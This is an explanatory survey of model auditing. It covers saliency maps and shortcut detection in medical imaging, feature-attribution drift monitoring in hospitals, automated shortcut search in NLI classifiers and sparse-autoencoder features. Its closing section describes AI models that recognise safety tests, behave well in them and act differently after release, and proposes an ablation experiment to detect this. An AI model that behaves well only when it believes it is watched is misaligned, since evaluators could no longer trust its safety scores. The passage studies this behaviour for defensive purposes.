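For the transformer, the AUC of enrichment was between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site. The researchers also built an error detector that combined confidence with the model's consistency on mirrored images, and calibrated it at the NIH. Adding enrichment to this detector made little difference, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, it lowered the detector's AUC for the convolutional network by 0.023. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH after accounting for confidence, but with fewer in Hanoi, so the detector adjusted its estimates there in the wrong direction.

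In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% when keeping the half with the highest enrichment.

Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the weight-randomisation check, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false finding, like a correct one, rests on strong evidence inside the chest. They reduced each map to one number and did not involve doctors, who might notice more than whether the highlighted area is inside the chest.

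The result also provides little evidence about whether explanations can reveal shortcuts. If a model relied on a corner marker for all its findings, enrichment would be low for both correct and false findings, so it could not distinguish them, even though the maps would show the model's reliance on the marker.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attributions can reply that nobody should treat a map as conclusive. Adebayo and colleagues themselves describe the normal use as inspecting a collection of maps, forming a hypothesis about the model and then examining it. Researchers found the aeroplane padding and the markers on COVID-19 X-rays this way. False alarms would then waste some time but do no lasting harm, because an intervention test would rule them out.

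This reply deals well with the evidence on false alarms but less well with the evidence on missed flaws. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a tag, and the maps highlight it for 8 of those 10 and for 36 of the 90 sound models. The auditor then has 44 suspect models, and intervention tests can identify the 8 that do rely on the tag. Nobody tests the other two that rely on it, because the maps gave no reason to suspect them. If the shortcut were a blur instead of a tag, most of the ten might go undetected.

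The reply also assumes that somebody runs the tests. A reviewer who is short of time and has only the maps may reject a sound model because the maps highlight a tag, or approve a flawed one because the maps look sensible.

### Testing the explanation method first

An auditor can measure both kinds of error before relying on a method. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose a cue that resembles the suspected kind of shortcut in size, position and visibility. Success with a tag is little evidence about blur, and success with one word is little evidence about two.
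2. Train a shortcut model on data in which the cue accompanies one class. Train a clean model on data in which the cue appears equally often in every class, so that it is familiar but useless. Use the same architecture as the model under audit, and several seeds.
3. Confirm with an intervention test, not with explanations, that the first model relies on the cue and the second does not.
4. Compute explanations for both models with identical settings, on inputs with and without the cue.
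5. Give them to reviewers who know neither the cue nor which model is which. Count how often they miss the shortcut and how often they accuse the clean model.
6. Fix the settings that work best, repeat the test with a new cue, and only then explain the real model.

The clean model is the part auditors are most likely to leave out. Without it, a method that highlights every tag would appear perfect. The number of trials matters too. If reviewers recognise the shortcut in 20 out of 20 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

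An auditor who cannot retrain the vendor's model can run the procedure on a similar one, but the LSTM and BERT results show that findings can transfer poorly between architectures. A model's builder can also manipulate its explanations, as earlier work cited by Adebayo and colleagues shows.

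## Detecting input shifts from feature contributions

Testing a model and its explanations before release can't rule out later changes in the inputs. A hospital may begin to see different patients, or its software may start sending the same information in a different form. An auditor who tracks attributions over time can often identify which feature such a change has affected, and can practice this monitoring before anyone relies on the model.

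### Changes in population, relation and encoding

*One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) distinguishes virtual drift, which is a change in the input distribution P(X), from real drift, which is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the inputs.

When an emergency department gets fewer minor injuries, its mix of patients changes, which is virtual drift. The model may be as accurate as before for each kind of patient, but its average error will rise if it was always less accurate for the patients who remain. When a new technique shortens an operation, the same inputs go with a shorter duration. This change in the relation between inputs and label is real drift, and it makes what the model learned out of date.

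A change in encoding alters only how the data describe the world. For example, a laboratory might switch units, an administrator might renumber some codes, a form might leave a field blank, or a program might pad images differently (padding was the cue in the aeroplane pictures). Such a change can produce either kind of drift. If two equally busy operating rooms swap code numbers, each code is as frequent as before but now goes with different operations, so P(Y | X) changes for the recorded inputs. The remedy is to correct the data feed, because a model retrained on a mixture of old and new codes would learn from codes with inconsistent meanings.

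### Splitting the loss among the features

An average over all cases can hide a fault that affects few of them. If the two rooms handle 4% of a hospital's operations and the exchange raises the average error there by 25%, the overall error rises by only 1%. Normal weekly variation can easily be larger, and a run of easy cases can cancel the rise.

Loss attributions make such a fault easier to see. They are Shapley values for the error on a case instead of the prediction. For a case with inputs x and label y, let v(S) be the average loss when the features in S keep their real values and the others take values from a reference dataset. The loss then splits into

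ℓ(f(x), y) = v(∅) + Σⱼ φⱼ,

where v(∅) is the average loss when the model knows nothing about the case. A negative φⱼ means that feature j reduced the error, and a positive one means that it increased the error.

Suppose a model predicts an operation's duration from the room alone. Half of the operations are in room 6 and last 3 hours, and half are in room 13 and last 1 hour. For an operation in room 6, the model correctly predicts 3 hours, so the squared error is 0. Without the room, it would predict 3 hours half of the time and 1 hour the other half, with an average squared error of 2. The room's loss attribution is therefore 0 − 2 = −2. If someone then swaps the two rooms' codes in the data, the model predicts 1 hour for the same operation, the squared error is 4, and the attribution is 4 − 2 = +2.

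Ordinary attributions would not reveal this fault. The average prediction is 2 hours, so the room contributes +1 to half of the predictions and −1 to the other half, both before and after the exchange.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast way to compute loss attributions for tree models. The loss is not a linear function of the prediction, so the usual TreeSHAP values cannot simply be converted into loss attributions. The method instead compares each case with one reference case at a time and averages the results. The paper's experiments used 200 reference cases. The method treats the features as independent and approximates the Shapley values of the loss. The auditor then averages each feature's loss attributions by week, or over a moving window of cases, and plots the averages over time.

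### How large a fault has to be

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 cases a week, and a fault raises the average loss by 0.02. The table compares how visible this rise is in the overall loss and in one feature's contribution to the loss, if the rise falls entirely on that feature.

| | Overall loss | The feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per case | 0.6 | 0.08 |
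| Standard error of the weekly average | 0.019 | 0.0025 |
| Rise of 0.02, in standard errors | about 1 | about 8 |
| Cases needed for a rise of three standard errors | 8,100 (eight weeks) | 144 (one day) |

The overall loss exceeds its normal level by at least one standard error in about one ordinary week in six, so nobody would investigate a rise of that size. A rise of eight standard errors in the feature's contribution is very unlikely to be chance. The contribution varies less than the overall loss because it leaves out most of what makes some cases harder than others.

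The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the normal averages from a long record of earlier weeks. If the auditor has only one earlier week for comparison, the rise in the overall loss is about 0.7 standard errors and the rise in the feature's contribution is about 5.6.

### Swapped operating rooms and two unplanned faults

Lundberg and colleagues tried loss attributions on hospital records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained a tree model on the first year of data to predict how long a patient would spend in the operating room, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13.

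The swap was not visible in the overall squared error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. That error had risen at the end of the training period, as expected, and later had short spikes that were hard to tell from random variation. The swap had a substantial effect on procedures in the affected rooms, but these were a small fraction of the total. The plot for the room 6 feature changed clearly at the swap, from negative to positive values.

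The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted and that data cleaning had missed. One appeared soon after the simulated deployment began, when the general anaesthesia feature's contribution to the error rose sharply for a short time. The cause was an encoding fault at one hospital, where a broken link between two parts of the record system had left the anaesthesia type blank for some procedures.

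The other problem was a change in how a feature related to the outcome. A feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, at first reduced the model's error but gradually became less useful and finally increased it. The hospital had introduced a faster type of catheter, improved another type and added specialised staff, so the procedures had become shorter. A test comparing early and late procedures gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The researchers tested the trend on the same data in which they had noticed it, but even multiplied by the number of features, the p-value is only about 10⁻¹⁵.

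These examples are good evidence that loss attributions can locate a fault that doesn't show in the overall loss, but simpler checks may also have worked. The average error for each room would probably have exposed the swap, and a count of blank fields might have caught the anaesthesia problem. Lundberg and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the plots. The main advantage of their method is that an auditor can apply it to every feature without first guessing which groups or fields to check.

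### Replays and silent trials

An auditor can run the same kind of replay before deployment. The auditor trains the model on older data, runs it on later periods in order, and watches the overall loss and the feature plots. The auditor can also plant a fault, such as a swapped code, to test whether the monitoring is sensitive enough.

A replay can be too optimistic if staff have since corrected the stored records. Lundberg and colleagues note that their batch-processing task was far less prone to errors than a real-time system. In a silent trial, which is closer to real use, the model receives live inputs at the new site and stores its predictions without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. Once the outcomes are known, the auditor computes the losses and their attributions.

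Keeping the predictions hidden protects patients from an untested model. It also keeps the outcomes independent of the model's advice, which matters in cases like the pneumonia model, where sending patients home would have changed their risk. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the predictions.

Some encoding faults can be detected before any patient outcomes are known. Suppose a model was trained on creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) in milligrams per decilitre, and a new hospital reports it in micromoles per litre. A normal value of 1 becomes about 88. A tree model would put nearly every patient above its highest creatinine threshold, so creatinine would contribute strongly to almost every prediction, and a few dozen patients would be enough to notice the pattern.

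The reference dataset for the attributions has to stay the same over time. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the reference dataset. If the software recalculates that average from each week's data, the feature's average attribution is zero every week, however much the inputs shift.

### Comparing attributions before the labels arrive

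Loss attributions suit tasks where the outcome is known soon, such as predicting the length of an operation. If the label takes months to arrive, the auditor can only compare the attributions of predictions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, train a second classifier to distinguish the attributions of new cases from those of validation cases. An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier can't separate the two groups, so there is no sign that the model uses its features differently. A higher AUC indicates a change, and the second classifier's weights suggest which features are involved. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) applies this approach with LIME as well as SHAP.

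Mougan and colleagues ran an experiment in which the label depended on the product of two features. They changed the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2 without changing either feature's own distribution. With 50,000 cases, tests on the individual inputs did not detect the change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. In another experiment, they shifted a feature unrelated to the label. The input test flagged the shift, but the attributions and predictions did not change detectably.

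Attributions do better in the first experiment partly because the input tests looked at one feature at a time. A classifier trained on all the raw inputs can also detect a changed correlation, as the researchers acknowledge in their comparison, but it would still raise an alarm about the irrelevant feature.

| Change | Tests on single inputs | Attributions of predictions | Attributions of the loss |
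|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally busy rooms exchange codes | No alarm | Possibly no alarm | Alarm |
| An operation becomes faster | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| A feature the model ignores shifts | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two interacting features become correlated | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm if errors change |

The table applies to interventional attributions and to shifts large enough to detect. Conditional attributions can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as in the earlier example of the lesion and the tag, and could then raise an alarm about it.

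Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to other parts of the United States in 2018. The attributions differed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. This shows that the model uses its inputs differently there, but not that it makes more mistakes. The researchers say their method cannot detect real drift or predict a loss of performance.

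### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

The pandemic caused a large natural shift in the inputs to the Southampton model that predicts hospital admissions. Duckworth and colleagues trained the model on 40,309 emergency attendances from before the pandemic. Its AUC was 0.856 on later pre-pandemic attendances and 0.826 on 4,726 attendances during the pandemic. In the first weeks of March 2020, the weekly AUC did not decline significantly, although patients' behaviour had already changed.

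Another summary score, average precision, rose during the pandemic even though the model performed worse. Average precision reflects how many of the model's predicted admissions are correct. It rose because a larger share of the patients needed admission, which makes a prediction of "admitted" more likely to be right. With the threshold set so that the model found 75% of actual admissions, it wrongly predicted admission for more of the patients who went home than before the pandemic.

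The researchers tracked each feature's share of the total attribution, |φⱼ| / Σₖ |φₖ|, averaged by week. They used shares because the higher admission rate made attributions larger overall. Respiration rate, mode of arrival and the detailed triage category gained importance, while the general descriptions of the patient's complaint lost importance.

Several changes contributed. The patient population changed because fewer people walked in with minor injuries. Staff recorded vital signs more often and relied on vague categories such as "unwell adult" until the hospital added a code for COVID-19. A model trained before then would treat the new code as missing data. The attributions identified the affected fields, but the researchers needed the attendance records and knowledge of the hospital to explain the changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review that cites this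 study, describes such methods as especially useful for finding the causes of a shift.

Shares can mislead an auditor looking for input shifts, because a change in one feature's attribution also changes the other features' shares. If three features have attributions of 2, 1 and 1, their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the first feature breaks and its attribution falls to 0, the other two rise to 50% each, although neither has changed. An auditor should therefore plot the unnormalised values as well.

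Duckworth and colleagues suggest that a fall in performance while attributions stay stable is a direct sign of real drift in the relation between features and outcome. But an encoding fault can produce the same pattern, as the exchanged room codes did, so the auditor should check the data feed before concluding that medical practice has changed.

### Attribution monitoring and plain input monitoring

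Plain input monitoring needs no model at all. A common measure is the population stability index, which divides a feature's values into bins and computes

PSI = Σ_b (q_b − p_b) × ln(q_b / p_b),

where p_b and q_b are the shares of reference cases and current cases in bin b. If the share of patients arriving by ambulance rises from 30% to 50%, the index is 0.17. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting anomalies in shipping data, reports drift if the index is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is below 0.05.

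Tests for input shifts can raise many harmless alarms. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, compared card transactions from a training period with those from four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, yet a supervised fraud classifier had no significant drop in performance in any period. The samples were so large, with about 354,000 transactions in the training period and 59,000 in each later one, that a gap of only 0.6 percentage points between cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level. A shift that is harmless for one model may still matter for another. On the same data, the F1 score of an unsupervised anomaly detector fell from 0.27 to 0.20, although changes in the fraud rate may explain part of that drop.

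Attributions can be much steadier than inputs. *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that the ranking of features by SHAP importance was almost the same in 2017 and 2018 (correlation 0.996). But one input had shifted from the training period by 2018, with a stability index of 0.33. The two comparisons cover different periods, and neither shows whether the model's errors increased.

Feature-importance rankings can also stay the same when a shift in the inputs makes a model perform worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to the inputs of tree models. For a random forest on artificial data, the AUC fell by about ten points, but the top five features by TreeSHAP importance and their order did not change. On a consumer survey, the AUC and the top five features did not change, but a classifier that compared the raw inputs flagged a shift.

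In a third experiment, Zafar and colleagues shifted age and race in a dataset used to predict reoffending. The false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the shift, so a monitor tracking only those features would have missed its role.

A top-five ranking is a coarse summary, and these experiments do not test comparing full attribution distributions, as *Explanation Shift* does. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and raising an alert if any one of them detects a change. Their combination raised an alert in all 22 reported comparisons, including some with practically no loss of performance, so the results do not show that it can recognise a harmless shift. The researchers acknowledge the risk of false alarms and leave testing it to future work.

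In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested monitors on both harmless and harmful shifts, running each kind of shift 30 times. Their model classified graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, and returned sets of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The main attribution monitor never raised an alarm when the shift was harmless, whereas one input monitor, at its default threshold, raised false alarms in 87% of runs. When the background links became denser, the 90% guarantee failed in all 30 runs, and the attribution monitor missed every failure.

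Input monitoring looked better after its thresholds were calibrated to produce no alarms on the harmless change. Two input monitors then detected the denser background in 100% and 97% of runs. One of them also gave earlier warnings overall, with a lead of 8 simulation steps compared with 3 for the attribution monitor. But this calibration requires examples of harmless change, which an auditor may not have. On real transaction networks without a shift, only the attribution monitor had no false alarms in 15 runs. A second attribution measure, which tracked how credit moved between parts of the graph, did detect the denser background. Szandala and Raczkowski conclude that the two kinds of monitoring complement each other.

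Their experiments also help to explain when attributions can change before errors do. If a model can recognise a class from either of two patterns and the first gradually disappears, it can stay accurate for a while by relying on the second, and its attributions move to the second pattern during that time. Across three types of gradual shift, the median alarm came 14 to 29 steps before the failure for models with a good enough second pattern. For the other models, it came 3.5 steps after the failure.

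### Deciding what an alarm means

With thousands of features, chance alone produces alarms. If each of 2,185 weekly averages raises an alarm when it is at least two standard errors from its usual value, about 100 will do so in an ordinary week. A limit of three standard errors reduces that to about six. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week at 5%, the limit has to be about 4.2 standard errors. The rise in the invented hospital, about eight standard errors, would exceed it. These figures assume that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which is unrealistic for codes that appear in only a few cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

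The effect of a fault can also be split among related features. If the rise of 0.02 were spread equally over four overlapping laboratory values, each contribution would rise by 0.005, or about two standard errors, which is below the limit of 4.2. Adding up the contributions of features from the same source can help, especially if they vary independently.

A fault in one feature can make a correct feature look faulty too. Suppose a model predicts a + b, both features are 1, the label is 2 and the reference values are 0. The squared error is 0, and each feature has a loss attribution of −2. If a fault changes the recorded value of a to 3, the squared error becomes 4 and both attributions rise to 0, so the plots for a and b would look the same, although b is correct.

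Undoing the suspected change can tell them apart. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) evaluates explanations of a shift by moving the features they identify as responsible back and checking whether performance recovers. In the example, restoring a to 1 removes the error, while restoring b has no effect because b hasn't changed. For the operating rooms, the auditor could swap the codes back in the stored inputs and rerun the model. This test doesn't work for the faster heart procedures, because their inputs were correct and the durations had changed.

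A change in attributions alone does not show that a model is making more errors. The importance of respiration rate in the Southampton model also rose in December 2019, possibly because of the flu season, but the weekly AUC remained stable. Getting labels for a random sample of recent cases is often the quickest way to find out whether a shift is harmful. With about 90 such cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%.

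## Checking language models

The hospital models had fixed input features, such as a room number or a laboratory value, which an auditor could follow from week to week. Text has no such features, because the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours and a cue may be something other than a word.

A language model that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer that "The editor thanked the writer" implies "The writer thanked the editor", because the sentences share all their words. Deleting any one word from the second sentence leaves the overlap complete, so attributions for single words would give the auditor little evidence of this reliance. Length, formatting and tone are equally hard to locate in a single word. In the experiments with planted words, attribution methods had trouble even with cues of only two words.

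The output can be harder to judge too. When a model writes an essay, each word has its own score, and the essay may be accurate but badly argued. A model that carries out a series of actions, such as writing and running code, may pass the final check by getting around it.

### From suspected cues to confirmed ones

Text classifiers return a single label, which makes them the easiest language models to audit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated search for their shortcuts. In the main experiment, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs.

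To begin the search, a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It has to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One line checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Because the patterns are code, every later stage can apply them in the same way. The language model proposed 625 patterns from a sample of 5,000 pairs. Software then removed duplicates, repaired or discarded faulty code and merged patterns that matched mostly the same examples, which left 172.

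The next stage tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in the data, using Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and repeats the test on a separate part of the sample. The odds ratio measures the strength of the association. It is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, 53% of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, and the odds ratio is 2.86, which implies that about 28% of pairs without a negation word are contradictions. The researchers kept the ten patterns with the best combined scores for association, frequency and precision.

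A pattern in the data is not necessarily one that the model uses. The screening stage therefore looks at examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. Suppose 200 pairs have a negation word but are not contradictions, and the model wrongly calls 60 of them contradictions. Among 400 non-contradictions without a negation word, it makes this mistake 40 times. The two rates are 30% and 10%, and the rate for all 600 pairs together is 16.7%. The test statistic is

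z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.167 × 0.833 × (1/200 + 1/400)) ≈ 6.2.

If negation words made no difference, a value this high would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. But the pairs with negation words may be harder in other ways, which could explain the extra mistakes. The screening was also lenient in practice, since all ten patterns passed it for both models.

The last stage is an intervention test. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The pattern's own code confirms that it is gone, and a language model from another developer judges whether the meaning has survived. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The effect of the edit is

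Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern. The researchers count a pattern as exploited if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both models |
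| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both models |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both models |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

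The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the same patterns passed in each of three training runs. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true, but this pattern is a doubtful example. The average fall was almost as large as for negation words, and the test may have had too few cases because the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions.

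Faulty edits could also produce some of the measured effect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. If each of the other six had lowered the probability from 100% to 0%, they would cause an average fall of 6 points. Their real contribution is probably much smaller, because the same editing procedure lowered RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points for three of the patterns.

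### Cues that an auditor might allow

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to film reviews, where they expected the intervention test to confirm none of the patterns found. The patterns with the strongest associations were lists of words such as "stupid" and "superb", which express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to recognise. Thirteen of these patterns across two collections were frequent enough to test, and none had a significant effect.

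This is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't mean the classifier ignores these words. An edit that preserves the meaning has to replace "superb" with something equally positive, so a classifier that relies entirely on positive words would still give the same answer. The test can detect reliance on a particular wording, but not on sentiment words in general.

For a toxic-comment filter, the search found six patterns containing words for religious, ethnic or sexual groups. Together, these patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled in the data, although the search had no access to those labels. A simpler search that ranked single words by their association with toxicity returned only insults in its top ten.

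All ten patterns for the filter passed the intervention test, including derogatory terms such as "idiot", whose removal lowered the probability of toxicity by about 67 points. An auditor would probably list such terms as admissible features, so a pattern can pass the test without being a shortcut. The individual effects are also uncertain, because the edits removed several patterns at once when they occurred together. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

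The same search can examine the data behind a model that writes longer answers. Developers often train such models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a collection of these preferences and found that length and formatting predicted the choice in one group of tasks, and headings in another. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This may not be a flaw, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. These results describe only the data, because the researchers did not test a model trained on it.

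### Features inside the model

Some shortcuts can't be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples of shortcuts their search would miss. An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for such cues in its activations instead.

Inside a language model, each word or piece of a word has an activation, which is a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A single position in this list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation x as a sum of a few directions,

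x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x).

Each direction vᵢ is an internal feature, fᵢ(x) is its strength in this text, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the sum does not reproduce. Training minimises the squared size of ε(x) plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one word. People then try to name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

In an invented example, the direction (1, 0) stands for "nurse", (0, 1) for "woman" and (0.6, 0.8) for "female nurse". The autoencoder can write the activation (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with total strength 7, or as 5 times the third, with total strength 5. The penalty is lower for the single combined feature. If almost all nurses in the training texts are women, the autoencoder may therefore merge profession and gender, making it impossible to remove one without damaging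 the other.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can use a model's internal features to remove a shortcut. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Even accuracy measured separately for each group in such data would not expose a classifier that recognised only gender, because the data contains no male nurses or female professors.

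The researchers first used integrated gradients, with zero as the reference, to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy. This left 67 features to inspect. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of these features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set their strengths to zero. They then evaluated the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

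| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time, so deleting the features removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. The comparison with neurons is strong evidence for using internal features, because almost none of the neurons had a meaning that people could recognise, and the researchers had to use the balanced data to choose them.

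Marks and colleagues present the method as one that doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because they created the confounding with gender themselves before judging the features. A reviewer who hadn't been told about the confounding might have kept some of the 55 features.

### What later tests of internal features found

The profession experiment has since become a benchmark. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a version that scores an autoencoder by removing features that encode the shortcut and testing how well a classifier then does on balanced data. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt et al. (2025) removed unwanted concepts while training a model for a new task. This eliminated the gender shortcut. In a second task, the model saw two multiple-choice questions together and had to answer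 the intended one. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios.

Other tests have been less favourable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a property of the text from a model's activations. On 113 datasets, it compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. The probes with autoencoder features did better on only 2.2% of the datasets, and they often did worse than logistic regression on eight test sets with an input shift.

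In one of these tests, a feature that seemed to represent mentions of a living room identified sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, so its name, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

The feature had learned something valid but narrow, which suggests that shortcuts were not the main problem. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by asking a language model to rank eight features by relevance and dropping the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks they examined, dropping them raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the input shift had lowered it.

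Internal features did reveal one real shortcut. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. However, the researchers also found this shortcut by checking which words and symbols a logistic regression responded to most.

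Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also found that sparse autoencoder features did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests when the inputs differed from the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A feature's name can be based on a shortcut. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active in texts containing reasoning than in other texts. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into texts without any reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. Such a feature may respond to words like "therefore" whether or not they are part of an argument, so an auditor who trusted the name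 "reasoning" could mistake a response to those words for reasoning.

One possible cause is that current training methods lead autoencoders to learn shortcuts instead of features that generalise, as *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests. The paper reports better or similar scores on the shortcut-removal benchmark with a modified training method.

### Whether interpretation can count as evaluation

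Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that studying a model's internal mechanisms could evaluate it in a way that scores cannot. An interpretation could help developers repair a known fault, detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer, or predict failures on untested inputs.

Lee and colleagues require interpretations to meet scientific standards. A claim about a mechanism must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It must also be reproducible across runs and small changes to the input, and predict what the model will do in new conditions.

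Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form, although the English sentence gives no gender. Suppose that a neuron causes the model to choose "el", and that in the available texts all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from a profession, or it could represent "man". Both interpretations fit the available texts equally well. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish them, because the two interpretations predict different activations on those sentences.

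In this example, the answer comes from testing new sentences, but the interpretation identifies which sentences are worth testing. The living-room feature is a small real example. Its poor performance in French suggested that it responded only to the English phrase, and translations into other languages tested that explanation.

Lee and colleagues have serious doubts about current methods. Changing an internal feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different features can appear to explain the same behaviour. They also cite a feature linked to refusing requests that was found in chat conversations but did not carry over to web text. They assess four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" for the other two. Probes do best, with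 a "yes" for reproducibility and two "maybes". These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and the paper's argument is mostly about what interpretation could do if people had reason to trust it.

### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

In safety tests, evaluators give a model an opportunity to do something harmful, such as deleting records that would expose its mistake, and count how often it does so. These situations are usually artificial. A model that recognises them may behave well in tests and differently in use, and its safety score would then depend on a cue that is missing after release.

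This is a practical concern. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and observed that it showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. But a model's ability to recognise a test does not prove that its good behaviour depends on that ability, just as the pneumonia network's ability to recognise a hospital did not prove that it used that information in its predictions.

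An auditor with access to the model's internals could test the dependence with the kind of intervention Marks and colleagues used for gender. The auditor collects pairs of prompts that describe the same task, one obviously artificial and one realistic, and uses their activations to compute a concept vector for "this is a test". The auditor then repeats the safety test with the same prompt while removing that vector's direction from the model's activations, which weakens the internal sign of a test.

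In a hypothetical example, the model does harm in 10 of 500 normal runs, in 60 of 500 with the direction removed, and in 12 of 500 with a random direction of the same size removed instead. The rise from 2% to 12% would be strong evidence that the good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test. If removing the random direction had caused the same rise, general damage to the model would be a better explanation.

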